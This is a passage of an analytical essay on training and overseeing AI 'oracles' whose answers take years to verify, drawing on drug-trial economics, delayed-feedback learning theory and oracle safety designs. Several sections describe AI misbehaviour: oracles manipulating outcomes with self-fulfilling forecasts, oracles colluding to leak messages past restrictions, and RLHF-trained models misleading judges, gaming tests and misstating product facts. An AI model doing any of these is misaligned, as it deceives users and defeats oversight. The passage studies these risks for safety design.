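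A company may prefer the shorter trial because it puts too little weight on distant profits, which economists call short-termism. A longer trial also leaves it less time under patent, because a US patent lasts 20 years from filing and companies usually file before trials begin.

A simple calculation shows how much the patent adds. Take two drugs with the same yearly sales, one needing five years of tests and the other ten, and discount at 10 per cent. If each had ten years of protected sales after approval, the five-year drug would be worth about 60 per cent more. With patents that expire 20 years after filing, it gets fifteen protected years against ten and is worth about twice as much. (US law can restore some of the lost time, which would narrow the gap.)

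Budish and colleagues studied four decades of cancer research. According to Medical Xpress (2015), they combined the US National Cancer Institute's registry of clinical trials with national data on cancer incidence and survival. This let them compare the number of trials for each type and stage of cancer with how long patients lived.

Cancers with better survival attracted fewer trials. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, where five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded trials, and the number of privately funded trials was lower by a further 4.4 per cent. So public funders favoured quick trials too, but companies did so more strongly. In lung cancer, for example, Budish and colleagues noted in the study's working paper that regulators had approved eight new drugs in the previous five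 years, all for the most advanced form of the disease.

The correlation alone doesn't show that long trials cause the shortage. Patients with deadly cancers may want new drugs more urgently, and early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs. Doctors also have a reason to begin with the sickest patients. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the traditional order as testing a new drug in advanced disease first, then confirming the effect in earlier stages.

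To separate the effect of the wait from these other explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators routinely accept blood cell counts as an early indicator in these cancers, so trials need not run longer when patients survive longer. If slow trials discourage research, the usual shortage of research should be smaller for these cancers. The survival data fit that prediction. The American Economic Association reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while gains in other cancers were concentrated among the deadliest.

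The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research than solid tumours. Regulators relied on early indicators in 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 per cent for solid tumours. The study's estimates imply that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

Blood cancers provide the best evidence in the study, but they differ from solid tumours in more than trial length. Surgeons can often remove an early solid tumour, which leaves less for a drug to do, but they can't remove a leukaemia. Differences like this could explain some of the gap in survival gains.

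*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the finding on other grounds. It found that companies mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and three of those four have high five-year survival even at stage III. This is weak counter-evidence because these cancers are very common, which gives companies a large market for treatments. A count by organ also doesn't separate early-stage from late-stage trials, so a company's breast cancer trials could all be limited to patients with advanced disease.

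### The missing life-years

Budish and colleagues also estimated what patients lost, as Williams describes in *What inventions are we missing?* (2019). They used the difference in survival gains between blood cancers and other cancers to estimate a loss of 1.07 life-years per patient. They then applied this, stage by stage, to the patients diagnosed in the United States in 2003 and estimated a total loss of 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at the standard value of $100,000 per life-year.

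The total holds only if longer waits caused the whole survival gap. If biology caused half of it, the estimate would halve to 445,000 life-years. That would still be a very large loss, but the figure is better read as an indication of scale than as a count.

The study can't show how much of the distortion comes from short-termism and how much from patents, so it doesn't show how well longer patents would work. Williams told MIT News that the result "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives. The researchers suggested three responses: wider use of valid early indicators, public subsidies for slow projects, and changes to patents.

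### Would people neglect slow questions to an oracle?

The cancer study is about which trials people fund, so applying it to what people ask an oracle is an inference. Asking is so easy that a company could request a thousand drugs for early-stage cancer in an afternoon, and the length of the trials wouldn't deter it. The shift would more likely appear later, when the company chose which answers to test.

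Over time, the wait could also change which questions people ask. People tend to stop asking for things they can't follow up. Companies that sell oracles would find it easier to advertise success on questions with quick verdicts, and would have more results from those questions to use in training. Users who saw an oracle do well on code and mathematics would bring it more questions of that kind. Cao and Yang observe that AI-assisted discovery has moved fastest where checks are easy and automated. That fits this pattern, but it would also fit if AI were simply better at those subjects.

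The shift might be large. If the estimate of 7 to 23 per cent a year applied to oracle answers and compounded, an answer whose correctness showed after one year would attract about two to six times as much investment as an equally valuable one that took ten years. Applying a result about cancer drugs to oracle answers is a large extrapolation, and only the direction of the shift seems reasonably likely.

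Who pays for the follow-up would also matter. A government testing the housing policy has no patent that could expire during the wait, but elections every few years give it a different reason to want quick results. The cancer data suggest that public money would reduce the neglect of slow questions but not end it. To correct for this, a funder could reserve part of its budget for answers that take years to check, and record which promising answers nobody had tested.

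## Training and rewarding an oracle on late results

Developers could train an oracle on its own results, rewarding it when a drug works and penalising it when one fails. For the ten-year drug, the first reward would come ten years after the answer, which would slow learning. The delay also affects which answers earn a reward, because an answer has ten years to influence the outcome that decides its score.

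### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

- people agree on what a good answer is
- a check takes seconds
- many answers can go through the check at once
- the check tracks quality closely
- answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed

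His main reason is that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which needs scored answers, so quicker checks allow more adjustments.

The ten-year drug does well on the first condition but badly on the second. Wei's example of a slow check is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but testing it on a general population would take years.

The "law" is a generalisation from experience, and its main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks. Wei points out that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. AI's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on slow tasks, which hardly any benchmark contains.

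Wei also suggests that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key. For drugs, the closest equivalent to an answer key is the record of old trials.

### What delay costs a learner

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delayed feedback can reduce a learner's reward. The learner makes a series of choices and finds out only later how each turned out. They measure its losses by *regret*, the total reward from always making the single best choice minus the reward the learner actually got.

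In a stable setting, where outcomes always follow the same probabilities, the expected regret after *n* choices is at most:

*R*(*n*) ≤ *R*₀(*n*) + Σ Δᵢ*G*ᵢ

Here *R*₀(*n*) is the expected regret without delay, Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is on average than the best option, and *G*ᵢ is the expected peak number of results outstanding for option *i*.

Suppose people ask the drug oracle 1,000 questions a year, five times the number assumed earlier. It will give 10,000 answers before the first result arrives. Suppose it also has two methods of designing molecules, one that produces a working drug 20 per cent of the time and one that does so 15 per cent of the time. The delay then means losing at most 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 working drugs. That is a serious loss, but it doesn't keep growing. Over a century and 100,000 answers, it averages at most one lost drug per 200 answers.

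The penalty stays fixed because a result from year one is as informative in year eleven as a new one would be. The algorithm stores the results for each method and uses them as they come in.

The adversarial setting drops the assumption of stability. Outcomes may change in any way at all, including the way that hurts the learner most. If *f*(*n*) is the most regret the learner can have without delay, and *G* is the expected peak number of outstanding results, the bound becomes:

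*R*(*n*) ≤ (*G* + 1) × *f*(*n*/(*G* + 1))

The algorithm behind this bound runs many copies of the learner. Each copy answers one question and waits for the result before taking another. With 10,000 results outstanding, the system needs 10,001 copies, and each copy answers about six questions in sixty years. The copies don't learn from each other, so the system needs 10,001 times as many questions to guarantee the same average regret. An average regret that would take ten years to guarantee without delay would take about 100,000 years.

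That worst case may be too pessimistic. Joulani and colleagues proved that a multiplied penalty is unavoidable, but only for the case where the learner also finds out how its rejected options would have done. In that case, an opponent can defeat any learner by changing the rule each time results about the old rule start to arrive.

*Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) describes a later refinement in which the learner skips answers with very long delays, accepts the loss on them and learns from the rest. This can make total regret much lower. But if a general-purpose oracle answered 50 drug questions among a million about computer code, skipping the late drug results would hardly change its total regret, and it would never learn anything about drugs.

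Drug design is probably closer to the stable setting, since a molecule that slows a disease today should still do so in ten years. The housing policy is closer to the adversarial one, because labour markets change. Neither setting fits a modern AI model exactly, because such a model can apply what it learns from one question to another, while the learners in these settings choose from a fixed list.

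In the stable setting, the loss depends on the number of answers given without feedback. At 1,000 questions a year, a two-week delay leaves about 38 results outstanding, and the loss in the example falls from 500 working drugs to about two.

### When the model changes before the verdict

Joulani and colleagues assume that the same learner is still in use when the results arrive. AI developers release new models several times a year, and the leading model can lose its place within weeks. If a developer replaced its oracle every six months, the trial results would arrive about twenty versions after the version that proposed the drug.

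The developer could still train the newest version on the result, which would teach it something about that molecule but less about its own way of choosing molecules. If asked the original question, the new version would probably propose a different molecule that nobody had tested.

Forecasting questions avoid this problem. Every version of a model can predict whether a named molecule will pass its trial, and the developer can score all the predictions against the same trial result. A developer could also use old trials as forecasting questions for new models, as long as the models had no access to the results.

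### Training on the recent past

Several research groups have trained models in this way on news events. A model's knowledge stops where its training text ends, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, train theirs to predict later events whose outcomes people already know. They reject waiting for new events as "too slow as a feedback loop for training".

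Researchers trained a small language model to forecast events in the news. They used other language models to turn about 248,000 news articles, none later than April 2025, into roughly 52,000 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. They had to remove hints that gave away the answers, because a model trained with the hints left in got worse at forecasting. After training, the small model matched much larger commercial ones on questions about events from May to August 2025.

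In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with horizons of days to several weeks. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training strengthened the reasoning behind those that scored better than the average of the four. They then tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, improved from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better), and its calibration error fell by half. A model seven times the size scored 0.211 without this training.

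The starting point was very weak, since always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. But the trained model's lead over the larger one suggests it learned something useful from the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar score of 0.190 on a different set of questions, after training on a sample of 100,000.

Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with web searches limited to pages published before each question's cutoff. Training improved its calibration by 30 to 40 per cent. The model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The test had 265 questions, so that gap is probably too small to mean much, and Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.5 with newer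 models by the time the paper appeared. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses each outcome to train an agent's decisions at several dates before the event. A version for drug trials could learn to revise its forecast as a trial went on.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that, after enough training on outcomes, models may drift towards forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent, which is probably a sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly.

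These results show that a model can be trained on outcomes that take weeks to arrive, but the researchers avoided the delay by using events that were already over. Turtel and colleagues say they did not test learning from new outcomes while a model is in use.

The same method is much harder to apply to a ten-year wait. The model could use only information from before the trial results came out. For a ten-year forecast settled in October 2026, that information would have to end by October 2016, which would exclude the last decade of biology. There are also far fewer finished drug trials than news events.

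Developers could instead train on short forecasts and hope that the skill carries over to long ones. Chandak and colleagues reported encouraging results: their training improved calibration on unrelated benchmarks and made the model's long-term forecasts more consistent with one another. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and nobody can check the ten-year ones until the ten years have passed.

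Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) accept in *Apodex Discovery*, a report from the AI company Apodex, that outcome scores for the most valuable problems may take months or years. In the meantime, they grade how the system investigated, which is closer to process supervision.

### Answers that bring about their own success

A forecast cannot change an event that is already over, but once people act on an oracle's answers, rewarding it for being right can favour answers that make themselves come true. In an Alignment Forum essay, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts a rise in share prices. People buy because of the prediction, and prices rise. If it had predicted a fall, people would have sold, and prices would have fallen.

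Something similar could happen with a drug if the reward depended on approval. Suppose a forecast of 80 per cent would persuade investors to pay for thorough trials, making the chance of approval 80 per cent, while a forecast of 30 per cent would scare many of them away, making the chance 30 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate. But under a squared-error score, the expected penalty for an accurate forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for the first and 0.21 for the second. An oracle that minimised its expected penalty would choose 80 per cent.

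The oracle might do even better by forecasting that the drug has a zero chance of approval. If that forecast made every investor leave, nobody would test the drug, it would never be approved, and the oracle would get a perfect score even though the drug might have worked.

A long wait gives the oracle more chances to influence the result. At 1,000 questions a year, it would give another 10,000 answers during a ten-year wait for the first result. Rubi and Johannes distinguish between an oracle that tries to be accurate when it answers and one that tries to be proved right later. The second kind could use later answers to help an earlier forecast come true, for instance by advising hospitals to join the drug's trial. The two kinds would look the same in training on past events, because neither could have influenced them.

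Rubi and Johannes also give a reason for optimism. In training, an oracle that simply reports its best estimate earns as much reward as one that works out which forecast would score highest, and it uses less computation. Training may therefore produce an oracle that reports its best estimate, though they do not think anyone can yet guarantee this.

Researchers could remove much of the problem in blinded drug trials by basing the oracle's reward on the difference between the group taking the drug and the group not taking it. Neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug, so their trust in the oracle can't easily favour one group. The difference would therefore be much harder to influence than approval or sales. Economists have no equally good protection for the housing policy, because families and employers would know about it.

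### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and the reward is:

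*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I*_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *F* is the true value. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means an oracle gets the best expected score by giving its true expectation.

One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², where *o* is the oracle's answer. Let *F* be 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the oracle believes there is a 20 per cent chance that it works. An answer of 0.2 has an expected score of −0.16, compared with −0.20 for an answer of 0 and −0.25 for an answer of 0.5. Any answer above or below 0.2 has a lower expected score.

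The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only for erased answers, which nobody reads. This assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained counterfactual network would predict 6, and publishing that would raise the profit to 7.8. A network rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would have had to predict 10.5, the only figure that would still be correct after publication. The counterfactual network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw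 its answer. This limitation matters much less for predictions about a molecule than for company profits, because a molecule acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone has read a forecast.

### What hidden answers would cost

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work will give a useful answer only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased. Suppose the system erases 1 per cent of 1,000 answers a year. Ten treatments a year then need a ten-year trial, which costs $5 billion a year if each trial costs $500 million. The first scores arrive in year ten, and collecting a thousand takes about 110 years. People may also test many of the treatments whose forecasts they read, but the oracle can't be rewarded on those results.

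After an erasure, people also must not ask another oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict that they would, and its answer would then describe a world that the second oracle had influenced. It is easy to avoid a question about next month's share price, but doctors would find it much harder to avoid one about their patients' disease for ten years. Rubi and Johannes expect that users would ask again in different words, which would spoil the training signal.

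A stricter version of the rule allows no new questions until the result for the hidden answer is known. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, the oracle would answer about 100 questions, or five weeks' worth, and then none for ten years. Rarer erasures would let it answer questions for longer between these gaps, but it would learn almost nothing, because it learns only from erasures.

The scheme fails if the oracle has to invent the molecule. Chemists can't make a molecule from a formula that nobody is allowed to read. An automated laboratory might make it, but doctors would then have to give patients a substance that no person had examined. The counterfactual oracle can therefore predict whether a known molecule is likely to work, but this scheme can't safely train it to design new ones.

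People could work around this by giving the oracle a list of 100 known molecules and asking for the best. After an erasure they would test one at random, and they could use the result only if that molecule was the oracle's choice. With ten erasures a year, that would happen about once a decade. Asking for a probability for every molecule on the list would be better, because people could then use every result to score one of the forecasts.

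### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of 1,024 known molecules. Choosing one of 1,024 names conveys ten bits of information, which leaves little room for a manipulative message. People can test the chosen molecule openly and reward the oracle based on the result.

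People who read the oracle's answer can still act in ways that make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Where success is hard to judge on its own, they suggest testing the oracle's choice against a random one from the list of possible answers and rewarding the oracle for the difference.

Each reward must also cover only one answer. An oracle rewarded over many answers could spread a dangerous message across them, with each part harmless on its own. Using several oracles does not solve this, because two could cooperate if one gives the first five bits of an answer, the other gives the next five, and nobody can check the first part alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider several oracles safe only if people settle each one's reward before asking the next.

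With a ten-year latency, this rule allows six questions in sixty years. If the oracle chooses among 1,024 molecules each time, each answer conveys ten bits, and the six answers together convey 60 bits, less than a short sentence of text. Splitting a question into ten yes-or-no questions would still use ten bits.

Six results would also be a poor basis for judging the oracle. Suppose the trials are perfect and three of its six molecules work. If a randomly chosen molecule had a 20 per cent chance of working, an oracle with no skill would have a 10 per cent chance of picking at least three that work. After sixty years, users still could not be confident that the oracle had any skill.

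### The 2019 contest and shorter episodes

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to these two kinds of oracle, in an online post called *Contest*. After seeing some entries, he also required entrants to state how they would calculate the outcome and how long each episode would last. An episode is the period over which an oracle's reward for one answer is determined. The oracle had to receive its reward by the end of the episode, even if that meant estimating the outcome.

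Most entrants who gave a length chose a week, a month or a few months. One of the longest episodes was for a question about which private company should run a country's prisons. The entrant proposed to follow prisoners released over four years and score the oracle at the end of year eight, so that even those released last would have had time to reoffend. If people settle each reward before asking again, the length of the episode limits the number of questions:

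| Question | Episode | Questions in sixty years |
|---|---|---|
| Which share will do best this week? | One week | About 3,100 |
| Which research team should we fund? | One year | 60 |
| Which company should run the prisons? | Eight years | 7 |
| Which molecule will slow the disease? | Ten years | 6 |
| Which material will last? | Sixty years | 1 |

In discussing overlapping episodes, one entrant suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message that people would write to their past selves a week later. The same entrant warned that if next week's message drew on another oracle's prediction for the week after, and so on, the chain could reach decades ahead. A hostile AI that arose at the far end could then send messages back along it to the present.

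The entrant suggested, as a precaution, using only short-range oracles and never using one while another's prediction was still open. But the whole world would have to cooperate, and people would be tempted to use longer or overlapping ranges to gain an advantage. The entrant concluded that nobody should use oracles that can give long answers.

One reply called this too categorical, since such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. Another discussion led to a milder rule, in which people stop using oracles for *N* days only when an *N*-day oracle has an erasure, and insurance pays for the interruption. The entrant called this "a big improvement", although a danger from single predictions remained. The rule is manageable for a one-week oracle, but an erasure with a ten-year oracle would mean stopping for ten years.

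Other participants doubted that rules about episodes would be enough. One argued that an oracle that cares about more than its current question is a problem whether or not the episodes overlap. The same participant wanted evidence that training would produce an oracle with the right motives, not just an argument that the reward favoured them. Rubi and Johannes later similarly wrote that current methods cannot confirm that an oracle considers each answer in isolation.

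Developers could shorten the episode for the drug question to one year and base the reward on an expert's estimate or an early measurement. The oracle would then learn to give answers that look good after a year, including some that later turn out to be wrong.

Rubi and Johannes also mention chaining short predictions together. In year one, the oracle could forecast what it will say about the drug in year two, and be rewarded when the second forecast appears. After nine such steps, it would forecast the trial result itself. Each episode would last only a year. But an oracle that answered "20 per cent" every year would get a perfect score on the first nine forecasts without knowing anything about the drug.

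## How harm builds up before the verdict

An oracle rewarded on one-year results would sometimes give answers that pass every early check but later prove wrong or harmful. If people start using such an answer before the verdict, most of the damage may already be unavoidable by the time anyone notices it.

### A model of exposure

Suppose 100,000 people a year start taking a drug that an oracle proposed, and the drug gives 1 in 1,000 of them a serious illness exactly ten years after the first dose. Suppose also that regulators need to see 20 cases before they suspect the drug. Nobody falls ill from it for the first ten years. After that there are 100 cases a year, so the twentieth appears 10.2 years after the drug was introduced.

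By then 1.02 million people have taken the drug, with a total exposure of about 5.2 million person-years. (Exposure is the number of people who depend on an answer multiplied by how long they have depended on it.) Of these people, 20 are ill and another 1,000 will become ill. Those 1,000 cases are committed harm, which will still occur after the fault is found because the exposure has already happened. Withdrawing the drug protects future patients but cannot prevent these cases.

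If *u* people start each year, a share *h* of them fall ill after *T* years, and the alarm takes *N* cases, then:

alarm = *T* + *N*/(*uh*) years after launch

committed cases = *uhT*

The number of cases needed for the alarm does not appear in the second line. If regulators acted on the very first case, the alarm would come about ten weeks sooner and the committed harm would still be 1,000 cases. Faster adoption barely helps with the alarm either, and it makes the harm much worse:

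| New users a year | Alarm | People who have used the drug | Committed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Year 12 | 120,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | Year 10.2 | 1.02 million | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Year 10.02 | 10.02 million | 10,000 |

Real illnesses take different lengths of time to appear, so the early cases can reveal the harm sooner. If cases were spread evenly between five and fifteen years after a patient's first dose, the twentieth case would appear in year 7, when 700,000 people had taken the drug. The committed harm would then be 680 cases instead of 1,000.

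The trial in the running example would miss this harm. It gives the drug to 2,500 patients and follows them for at most 6.6 years, so it would end before the first case. Even if researchers followed all 2,500 for longer, they would expect only two or three cases. A drug could therefore be judged effective years before anyone could judge its slowest side effect.

Another assumption in the model is that 20 cases are enough to raise suspicion about the drug. In practice, the number depends on how common the illness is among people who don't take it.

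### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. American doctors prescribed it for this purpose from 1940 to 1971, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. Use peaked in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when about 5 per cent of pregnant American women took the drug, according to the review *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* (2025).

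Between 1966 and 1969, doctors in Boston treated seven young women, aged 15 to 22, for a rare cancer of the vagina. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition*, this cancer typically develops in elderly women. Arthur Herbst, one of the doctors, recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that "none of us had heard of it in young people".

According to Arizona State University's account, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, the patients' mothers told Herbst that they had taken DES while pregnant. He and two colleagues added an eighth patient and compared each of the eight with four women born at the same hospital within five days of her. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 1 in 2.3 million. The study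 appeared in April 1971. That year the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women, but doctors in Europe continued until 1978.

Eight patients were enough to reveal the connection because the cancer was almost unknown at their age. Only about 1 in 1,000 daughters exposed to the drug developed it, the same rate as in the model, though this was about 40 times the usual risk. Herbst's team found one case in the records of another Boston hospital, which had treated 675 women with DES. A study that followed those women's daughters could easily have missed the connection.

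DES also caused harms much more common than cancer. The National Cancer Institute puts the risk of infertility by age 45 at 33 per cent for exposed daughters and 15 per cent for other women, and the risk of a premature delivery at 53 per cent and 18 per cent. Among 1,000 exposed daughters, there would be one cancer and about 180 extra cases of infertility. But infertility has many causes, and a doctor treating it in 1975 would have had little reason to ask about a pill the patient's mother took in 1950. Researchers had a reason to look for these other harms because DES had been linked to the cancer.

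Much of the exposure to DES could also have been avoided before anyone discovered the harm, because studies in the 1950s had already shown that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. Prescriptions declined, but some doctors went on giving it to pregnant women until the cancer study.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck launched as Vioxx in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so no individual case looked strange.

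The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen protected the heart and rofecoxib did no harm.

A later trial, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, and it did have a placebo group. Bresalier and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the rate was 1.92 times as high on the drug. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004.

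Detecting an increase of that size takes about 74 events by the formula for event-driven trials, and APPROVe had 72. So researchers needed about nine times as many cases as Herbst's team. They also needed a randomised comparison, because counting heart attacks among users would have shown very little.

By then the drug had been on sale for five years. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied risks from studies to everyone who took the drug, so the true number could be quite different.

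Rofecoxib may have started raising the risk of heart attacks soon after people began taking it. The APPROVe paper originally reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, but the journal published a correction in 2006 after problems emerged with the analysis behind that claim. If the risk did begin sooner, the verdict was delayed more because heart attacks are common, which makes extra ones hard to detect, than because the drug acted slowly. More of the harm could probably still be prevented, too, because people who stopped taking rofecoxib could expect to lose much of the extra risk in time, whereas DES had done its damage before the daughters were born.

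### Aerated concrete

Builders used reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete, or RAAC, in British schools, hospitals and other public buildings from the 1950s to the 1990s, mostly as planks for flat roofs. Manufacturers made it without gravel, filled it with bubbles and hardened it with high-pressure steam. The planks were light, cheap and much weaker than ordinary concrete.

They could also deteriorate without showing it. Water can reach the steel bars through the porous concrete and rust them. In ordinary concrete, rusting steel usually cracks the surface and pushes pieces off, but aerated concrete is soft enough to absorb some of the rust's expansion. Other faults, such as a plank resting on too narrow a ledge, may be invisible until someone opens up the roof.

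The Building Research Establishment reported cracked and sagging planks of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) in 1996. In July 2018 part of the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed at a weekend, when the building was empty, and the Standing Committee on Structural Safety issued an alert the following year. On 31 August 2023, days before the start of term, the Department for Education told 104 schools and colleges in England to close affected buildings or rooms, because it had learned of recent failures in planks that had seemed safe. The department eventually confirmed RAAC in more than 230 schools and colleges.

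Waiting for a set number of collapses would have been a terrible way to detect this fault, so engineers had to find out which buildings contained the planks, often without good records, and inspect them. The sixty-year material in the running example could also be harder to check than it first appears, because an inspector may see nothing wrong in year fifty.

But unlike the daughters of women who took DES, the people under these roofs could still avoid the harm. Schools could move the children out, and engineers could prop up or replace the planks. It was mainly the cost and disruption that could no longer be avoided.

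### What early tests leave behind

Early tests remove the bad answers that fail early, so the bad answers that remain are mostly late-failing. Suppose an oracle proposes 1,000 drugs, of which 20 are sound, 80 will fail late and 900 would fail early. An early test passes all of the first two groups, because nothing is yet wrong with them, and passes 5 per cent of the early failures by mistake:

| | Before testing | Test passes 5% of early failures | Test passes almost none |
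|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fail late | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fail early | 900 | 45 | About 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | About 100 |
| Share that fail late | 8% | 55% | About 80% |

The test is still well worth running because it raises the share of sound drugs from 2 per cent to 14 per cent, or to 20 per cent if it is nearly perfect. But it removes none of the 80 late failures, and making it stricter won't remove them. A drug that has passed a very strict test is safer than one that has passed a lax test, but only against the faults the test can detect. Users may find it hard to believe that the late failures remain, because the drug looks safer.

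The result depends heavily on the assumption that there are four late failures for every sound drug. With 5 late failures instead of 80, only a fifth of the drugs that passed the near-perfect test would fail late. Nobody knows what the ratio would be for a future oracle's answers.

Training could increase the number of bad drugs that pass the early test. Suppose developers reward the oracle for proposing drugs that pass, until nearly all of its 1,000 proposals do. If the ratio of sound to bad drugs among those that pass stays the same, about 200 will be sound and 800 will fail late, ten times as many of each as before. The ratio could also get worse if drugs that merely pass are easier to design than sound ones.

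### Training on first impressions

Experiments with language models suggest that this last possibility is real. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made answers better or only more convincing.

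The model answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its output, depending on the set-up, although the share that was correct barely rose. In one version of the reading task, the chance that people accepted a wrong answer rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

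The programming task is closer to the problem with drugs. Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the human judges thought of.

These were small models, and the judges had little time. With a few hours and the full set of tests, the judges would have caught many of the errors. Extra hours of checking would help much less with a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

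In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied advice whose quality shows only after someone acts on it. In their main example, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product, such as a television that must have a particular screen resolution. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications. If customers rate the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a high rating by saying that a television has that resolution when it doesn't.

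An alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, a simulation then reveals what the customer got, and only then does the simulated customer rate the chatbot. Exaggerating can improve an immediate rating because it raises the customer's expectations, but it no longer helps when the rating depends on the simulated result, which doesn't change with how the chatbot described the product.

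Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally. But those who had used the one trained on immediate ratings had an average score below zero, the score for buying nothing.

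The method worked well here partly because the truth was already available. The simulation could look up whether the television had the right screen. It couldn't look up the long-term effects of the ten-year drug, and a simulation built on current biology would leave out any side effect that biologists don't yet know about. The method would still remove the oracle's incentive to oversell the drug, but it could reward the oracle for recommending one that fails late. Liang and colleagues say that outcomes with many stages and long horizons will need more elaborate simulations.

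### When one mistake affects many answers

The exposure model covers a single drug, but an oracle might propose thousands, and its mistakes may have a common cause. Suppose 2,000 of its drugs are in use and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing late harm. If the chances are independent, about 100 drugs will be harmful, almost certainly between 70 and 130. If the drugs all rely on the same belief about the liver, and would all be harmful if it were false, the average is still 100, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 2,000 are harmful and a 95 per cent chance that none are.

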